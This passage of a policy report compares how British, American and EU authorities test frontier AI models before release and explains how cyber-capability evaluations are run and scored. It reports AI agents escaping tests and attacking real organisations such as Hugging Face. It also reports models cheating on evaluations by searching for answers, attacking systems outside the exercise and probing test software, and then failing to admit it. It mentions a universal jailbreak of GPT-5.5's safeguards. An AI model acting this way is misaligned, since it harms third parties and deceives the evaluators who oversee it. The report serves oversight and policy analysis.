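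| Consequence of a bad result | The developer decides. Regulators cannot stop a release. | The developer decides, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by other means. |
| Publication | A regular general report and some findings on named models. | CAISI has reportedly had orders to stop publishing, and the framework is secret. |

The two countries have nearly the same legal basis for testing, and the depth of access looks similar, although neither publishes enough to compare individual tests. The UK does a wider range of work, probably in large part because it has more money. Trials with human participants and research on influence are expensive, and an organisation with $10 million a year has to choose which work to fund.

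The two governments differ more in what they can do outside the testing agreements. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies and has shown that it will use that authority. It can also decide whom they share models with. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The White House relented the following month. Britain has no comparable way to interfere with CAISI's access.

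### What AISI publishes

AISI's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025 and draws on two years of tests. It tracks results across the field, such as success on apprentice-level cyber tasks, which rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department promised to publish the report regularly. Such figures help a minister judge how fast the risks are growing, but they are less useful to a company choosing between two models, because the headline findings show that protection varies across developers without identifying whose is weak.

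AISI names models in other publications. It published a blog post on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI also disclosed in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests, and that it had changed its protocols as a result. The disclosure was as embarrassing for the institute as for the companies, so it is decent evidence that AISI doesn't publish only what flatters itself and its partners.

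But AISI chooses what to release, and the government won't say what it has tested. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without a list of tested models, outsiders can't tell whether AISI has published nothing about a model because it did well, because AISI found something too dangerous to publish, or because AISI never tested it. A list of names and dates would solve this without helping attackers. It might embarrass a developer that had refused access, which may be why the government prefers not to publish one.

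Parliament has also struggled to question the institute. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026, but AISI did not confirm one for almost two months and then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The top of government had become somewhat more open by the end of November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on growing risks.

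### Did a British test change a developer's safeguards?

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026. AISI tested the safeguards that should stop users from reaching the model's hacking abilities. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI says that it then dealt with the problem, and that its own campaign with outside testers confirmed that the final launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

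AISI clearly found a serious weakness, since OpenAI responded to it instead of disputing it. OpenAI probably changed its safeguards because of the finding, given the order of events and the company's own account. It is much less certain that the change worked. The evidence comes from OpenAI and from testers in its own campaign, and the people who first broke the safeguards did not get to try again on the version that customers received. This matters because a developer can block one jailbreak and leave open a close variant that the same attackers would quickly find.

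*Transformer* concludes that the public does not know whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release and has only OpenAI's word for it. That is slightly too harsh, because the outside testing provides some evidence. But a few more days of access to the final version would have answered most of the question. The problem is the timing of the agreement, which evidently did not secure a second test, and more money for AISI would not fix that.

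The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak also rose across the industry, from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, which the *Trends Report* counts as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI reported weaknesses to developers throughout this period, so it may deserve part of the credit, but the companies also had their own security teams and reasons to improve, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The six hours needed for GPT-5.5 is in the same range as the several hours reported in 2025, so it isn't evidence of further progress. Progress may not have stopped, though, since the tests may have covered different kinds of misuse.

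In the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet case, by contrast, Anthropic released the model despite the jailbreaks that the testers had reported. Developers seem to change safeguards in response to AISI's findings when they think the weakness matters and have time to fix it.

### Should Parliament put testing into law?

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Its main complaint, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, is that existing law applies mostly when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block it if the risks are unacceptable, and AISI has no statutory power to do either.

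The committee wants duties that increase with risk, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a single, independent statutory oversight body. That body could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The proposal goes well beyond AISI's work. The committee is at least as concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions as with models that can break into a network.

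Ludlam and her colleagues, lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn that one regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both a hospital and a law firm. They also note that people in the technology industry fear heavy rules would hold back British innovation, and that developers keep updating AI systems after release, so there is never a final version to approve. These updates are a problem for any test before release, but they are a better argument for testing again after major updates than for having no legal power to test. In the GPT-5.5 case, a right to examine the launch version would have helped.

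The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That may well be right about privacy, but it does not apply to a model's ability to attack computer systems, which no regulator has the power to test before release.

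A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, produced a plan closer to AISI's work. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of powers to get access to models and to halt their release. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government testers disagree about safety. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also heard that each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

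The business committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. It could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service.

The government has moved back and forth on whether to make testing before release mandatory. When asked about this in mid-2025, it said it would bring forward AI legislation, in line with its election manifesto, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By May 2026, Narayan was instead telling MPs about an approach that combined expertise within government through AISI, a larger private industry for checking AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", as Westminster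 Brief records. The human rights committee considers regulation at the point of use inadequate. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and plans to pursue it through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He has also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI advances (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026), which leaves room for a law but does not commit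 him to one.

The main argument for keeping testing voluntary is that trust gets AISI better access than compulsion would. A minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. De Zoete has also credited "trusted relationships" for AISI's ability to test models that represent leaps in capability. The argument is reasonable, because a law can make a company hand over a model more easily than it can make engineers explain how they built it, fix a broken interface during the test or mention a weakness nobody has asked about. A company might also share less with testers whose report could lead to a ban. The business committee's separate regulator would only partly remove that fear, because AISI's evidence would still inform the decisions.

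But the people making this argument run or oversee the voluntary system, and nobody can observe how much AISI would have received under a law. Trust also failed when other interests intervened. AISI could not recheck GPT-5.5, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it altogether. Even after Washington relented in October, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

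A British statute would not have solved that last problem. The business committee itself notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but if the US government told a company to keep its model from foreign testers, the company would probably obey and launch in Britain later, or not at all. A law would be more useful in ordinary cases, where no foreign government objects and the developer wants to launch on schedule. AISI could then insist on testing the version that customers will get, and a regulator could delay the release until it had.

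## What can the EU require before a model reaches its market?

The EU already has much of what Britain's parliamentary committees are asking for. The AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission can fine them or have a model taken off the market. But the Act does not generally require approval before release. Developers test their own models, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office, sometimes only on launch day. The Commission alone supervises these models, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI.

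### Classification and notification

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, starts the main training run for Tarn-5 on 1 March 2027 and wants to sell the model in the EU from 1 October. Two articles of the Act matter long before then.

Article 51 defines "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.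 The Commission lists test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Companies plan computing budgets before a long training run, so Tarn probably knows on the first day and has to notify by 15 March. The Commission therefore hears about Tarn-5 more than six months before launch, when even Tarn doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

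Tarn can argue in its notification that Tarn-5 is less capable than its size suggests, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells Tarn of its decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so Tarn would be unwise to stop its safety work while it waits for an answer. Publishing the model's weights would not exempt Tarn from these duties. The Act exempts some free and open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

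### Evaluation and mitigation

Article 55 gives Tarn four further duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The article does not specify how long the tests should last, who should run them or what result would be too dangerous.

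The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of the detail on these requirements. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These dangers cover much more than the American order's cyber benchmark and are close to what AISI studies.

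If Tarn has signed the Code and this is its first such model, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What Tarn does | What the EU receives or decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Starts the main training run, knowing that it will pass 10^25 operations. | Nothing yet. |
| By 15 March | Notifies the Commission under Article 52. | The Commission assesses any argument that the model poses no systemic risk. |
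| By 12 April | Confirms its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage the risks. | The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. |
| March to September | Runs light tests at set points during development, then a full risk assessment with external evaluators. | The Commission can ask questions. Its right to test is doubtful. |
| 1 October | Launches in the EU and files its Model Report. | The AI Office gives no approval. |
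| 22 October | Files the full report, if the AI Office let it file an interim version at launch. | The AI Office reads the complete evidence three weeks after launch. |
| By 1 April 2028 | Updates the report if Tarn-5 is still among its most capable models and has changed. | The AI Office gets the new version within five business days. |

Tarn sets measurable levels of risk in its framework, based on what a model can do. One level might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Tarn then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities. The Code allows Tarn to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise Tarn has to hold back or restrict the model, strengthen its protections and repeat the assessment.

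This is a serious commitment, but Tarn still sets its own threshold and judges its own work, as developers do in Britain. Unlike developers there, a signatory to the Code has to justify its threshold to a regulator with the power to investigate.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a new model. In it, Tarn has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it decided to proceed. Tarn also has to describe how the model will normally behave and what the company plans to develop over the next six months.

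Tarn must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks and explain how its staff elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it must add at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let an outsider check the method. For example, an official could notice that the model failed a hacking task because a software tool was broken. The American and British testers had to repair this kind of fault in OpenAI's o1.

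The AI Office must receive the report "by the time" the provider places the model on the market. Tarn could send it on the morning of the launch, leaving officials no time to influence the decision. If the AI Office believes Tarn is acting in good faith, Tarn can file the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the justification for the launch and any major changes to the risk landscape, but can leave out the detailed test results.

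Tarn may redact only what national security laws require. This exception could be important for American companies, because it would probably cover the NSA's classified benchmark results. The AI Office might then receive a report that lacks the best evidence on a model's hacking abilities.

The Code deals fairly well with updates after release, which are an argument in Britain against requiring approval beforehand. If Tarn deliberately changes Tarn-5 so much that the original justification may no longer hold, it has to complete a new risk assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. The public sees only a summary of the report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

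### External evaluators and the two exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, Tarn cannot rely on its own tests alone unless one of two exceptions applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring qualified independent evaluators to assess the model and the provider to give them adequate access. That access can include the model's internal states, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

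One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already completed the process. The two models' risk scenarios must not differ materially, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to add to the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and it applies similar protections to the others, it doesn't have to start from scratch with each. A new flagship that outperforms its predecessors on those benchmarks could not use this exception. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having completed the process, so the oldest reference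 models have had less scrutiny.

The other exception applies when a provider has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. This exception is more worrying because evaluators are scarce, and most of the leading ones are outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tarn would have to justify its failure to find one in the Model Report, so the AI Office could at least check the explanation. The Commission also plans to publish criteria for evaluators and to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027.

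The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It doesn't require the evaluator to be European. Tarn could therefore comply by using an American firm, without anyone in the EU testing the model before launch.

European researchers have better prospects of access once the model is on the market. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

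### Providers that have not signed

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act as one that does, but it has to show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". It is not bound by the Code's deadlines or its rule on external evaluators, but officials are likely to compare its methods with the Code when judging whether they are adequate.

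Signing had a practical advantage in the first year. From August 2025, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information from a model's provider. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent. The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing to answer.

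The AI Office can also test a model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it needs one of two grounds. Either the information it has obtained is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground is broad enough for the AI Office to test a model without suspecting the provider of anything.

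*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the access that the European Commission can demand. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see what the testers ask and train its next model on the answers. CAISI and AISI can only request this kind of access.

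The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep secrets safe. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

If the Commission dislikes what it finds, it has three options under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can request that the provider:

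- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation;
- reduce the risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that ignores these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn has a turnover of €20 billion, the Commission can fine it up to €600 million. The 7% maximum sometimes mentioned in press reports applies to other parts of the Act. Before fining Tarn, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

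The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which is the closest the EU comes to a veto over a launch. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so it can't block Tarn-5 merely because the model is very good at hacking. It would have to argue, for example, that Tarn had failed to reduce the risk as Article 55 requires.

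### Can the Commission test a model before it is on the market?

The Act does not clearly give the Commission the power to evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, August 2026) reported that it can evaluate them "before release".

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" but doesn't mention timing, so whether the Office can test a model before release depends on whether an unreleased model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* prints alongside the article, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), explains that this exclusion covers models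 used solely for those purposes, and that the provider must comply once it places the model on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. On a plain reading, Tarn-5 is only a development model throughout the summer of 2027, and the Commission has no right to test it.

However, there are respectable arguments that these rules can apply to an unreleased model. Tarn has to notify the Commission during training, which would make little sense otherwise. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. And the power to prevent a model from being made available seems to imply that the Commission can step in before launch.

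None of this gives the European Commission a right of access to models before release. A law can require a company to prepare for a launch without letting officials test the product beforehand. The Commission describes the notification duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". It could use an interim measure against a company that had failed to notify, or to stop further sales of a model already on the market, and neither use would require a power to test models before release. An implementing regulation can only settle how the Commission uses its existing powers under the Act and cannot add new ones.

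So the Commission probably cannot force Tarn to hand over a model that is still in development. The text leaves enough doubt for the Commission to try, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would then have to decide. Tarn could also agree to a test voluntarily, as developers do in the United States and Britain.

The position is different when a model is already on the EU market in the legal sense, even though the general public cannot use it. The guidelines interpret "placing on the market" generously, so that any route by which a model first becomes available in the EU counts. The Commission would have a stronger case for testing Tarn-5 before its public launch in three situations:

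- Tarn has given early commercial access to a bank in Frankfurt, perhaps as one of the "trusted partners" under the American order.
- Tarn already uses the model internally for work that is essential to a product it sells in the EU. Many AI companies use new models in-house before release, but how much of that use is "essential" is open to argument.
- Tarn-5 is really an older Tarn model with extra training. The guidelines treat a provider's later development as part of the same model's life, so the Commission could argue that the model is already on the market and ask for the upcoming version.

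Releasing a model in the United States does not count as placing it on the EU market. If Tarn releases Tarn-5 in the United States in August and in the EU in October, millions of people could be using it before the Commission has a clear right to demand the version without safeguards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission prepared for its new powers by adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It also launched tools for employees of AI companies to report violations in confidence and for users to report suspected breaches.

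Its first cases came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and attacked the Hugging Face platform, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, and that they might follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

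By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

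Lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act applied. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported the same disagreement in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The timing problem arises again here, because the company can argue that a model still under development when it escaped was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The argument is weaker for a model that was already on sale in the EU.

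The Code is more helpful to the Commission here. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and it requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. A signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Breaking the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

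In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November there was no public sign that the Commission had tested a model under Article 92, ordered a withdrawal or fined anyone under these rules. This is not surprising, since the powers had begun less than four months earlier and the Act encourages officials to ask for information first.

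### Objections from developers and from critics

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had a point about scope, since Article 55 does not explicitly require external evaluators or a Model Report on launch day. But signing is optional, and a company that doesn't sign has less certainty about what officials will accept. A better example of legal uncertainty is the dispute over how far the Act applies to unreleased models, which the Code did not cause.

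Developers also worry about delay. The Commission has done much to accommodate them by letting them file the Model Report late and requiring no waiting period before launch. The longest remaining delay is probably the 20 business days for external evaluation. A company can shorten it by booking evaluators early, but they may then examine an outdated version.

The computing threshold is crude, because better training methods can make a model more capable without using more computing power. Tarn's right to contest its classification and the Commission's power to designate smaller models reduce this problem, and the Commission must also adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

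The risk to trade secrets is harder to dismiss. A model's weights could be worth billions if stolen, and the implementing regulation allows outside experts to handle them. Those experts must keep the information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. But if the Commission has ordered the provider to switch off its logs, the provider loses one way of noticing misuse of an expert's account. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing on the provider's premises and keeping independent logs.

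Other critics think the rules demand too little. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter calling on EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. Uuk describes the letter in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can legally check these claims once a model is on the market, but it needs people who can run difficult cyber tests and recognise bad ones.

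## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems tested?

In a cyber test, the testers give a model a target system, some software tools and a computing budget, then record how far it gets on its own. The model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The testers' choices can greatly change the result. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with a small computing budget the best models of mid-2026 could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours, and with a budget twenty times larger they could reliably complete tasks that take about 14 hours.

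### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

Testers first decide which kind of attacker they are worried about. A beginner might want step-by-step advice from a model, a criminal gang might want it to break into hundreds of small firms unaided, and a foreign intelligence service might want it to find flaws that nobody else knows about. No single test covers all of these. Most of AISI's published cyber work tests whether a model can carry out an attack on its own once told to. OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, "Critical", is closer to what an intelligence service would want. *Path to Astra* mentions exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems and carrying out complete attacks on such targets.

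AISI's basic test is the "capture the flag" task. The testers hide a string of letters and numbers in a small simulated system, and the model has to break in to find it. Each task exercises a particular skill, such as attacking a website or taking apart a compiled program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 96 tasks, of which AISI uses 70 for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten.

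No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI has few tasks at this level, so one or two unusual ones could change that figure considerably.

Some tests give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to write an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack, and earns credit for each stage it completes, the last of which is running any code of its choice on the target. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 32%. That score doesn't show that Kimi K3 never reached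 the final stage, which matters most to a defender. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can link dozens of steps across many machines, as real attackers do. Short tasks can't test this. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

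A small chance of failure at each step makes a long attack much less likely to succeed. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no second tries would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real models can retry, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why a modest improvement in skill can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

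A second range, "Cooling Tower", adds systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not finish this range in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial controls.

### Removing safeguards and putting them back

AISI and CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for the comparison with Kimi K3, because a refusal hides what a model can do. The public versions have those filters, so the scores show what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model.

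Testers put the safeguards back to find out how hard they are to get past, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. A government needs to know both how capable a model is and how well its safeguards hold up, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may put the public in less danger than a weaker model with none.

The ability test matters far more for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't add filters to copies on other people's machines. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks even before its weights were public.

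### How large a budget?

Elicitation also depends on how much computing the testers allow, which they measure in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI caps short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and has used 50 million to look for the limits of their ability. On its ranges it allows 100 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

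AISI and Irregular, a private company that tests models, studied how a model's token budget affects its success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 20 million tokens, and the four after that require another 40 million. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

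Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so tests with a low token limit underestimate newer models more and make progress look slower. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the trend in measured ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. Eventually, more budget only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $85 each and three succeed, each success costs about $283. Testers can look for the budget that makes this figure lowest, and a government can also use the figure to judge which criminals could afford the attack.

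### Repeating, scoring and catching cheats

The same model may take a different route each time, so testers repeat their runs. AISI usually gives a model about five attempts at each short task and ten at a range. It can then report the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once or the average number of steps completed. Counting tasks solved at least once, the method used in the joint o1 report, gives a higher figure than the average success rate.

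CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to put easy and hard questions on the same scale. A model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). A score on this scale can look more reliable than the evidence behind it. Because CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using ExploitBench alone, it gave the model's score a wider margin of error.

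Testers also have to check how the model got its answer. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty use of tools that a pass rate would have hidden. These problems make a model look weaker than it is, while cheating makes it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

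AISI uses another model to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. They can't rely on asking the model, because models did not reliably admit what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. These checks slow testing and sometimes fail to make a test's results usable. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI has also had models cheat on its tests, and it built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

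### What the models have scored

Published results show that the leading models improved quickly on The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the source of the May figures.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI, April 2026 |
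| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | AISI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | AISI, May 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
| Most capable American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It was a newer "checkpoint", a snapshot from the training of nominally the same model. A government that tests an early checkpoint can therefore badly underestimate how capable the product that customers receive is.

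Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones just over three months after AISI first reported that any model had done so. AISI had earlier found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap gives defenders a short time to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards.

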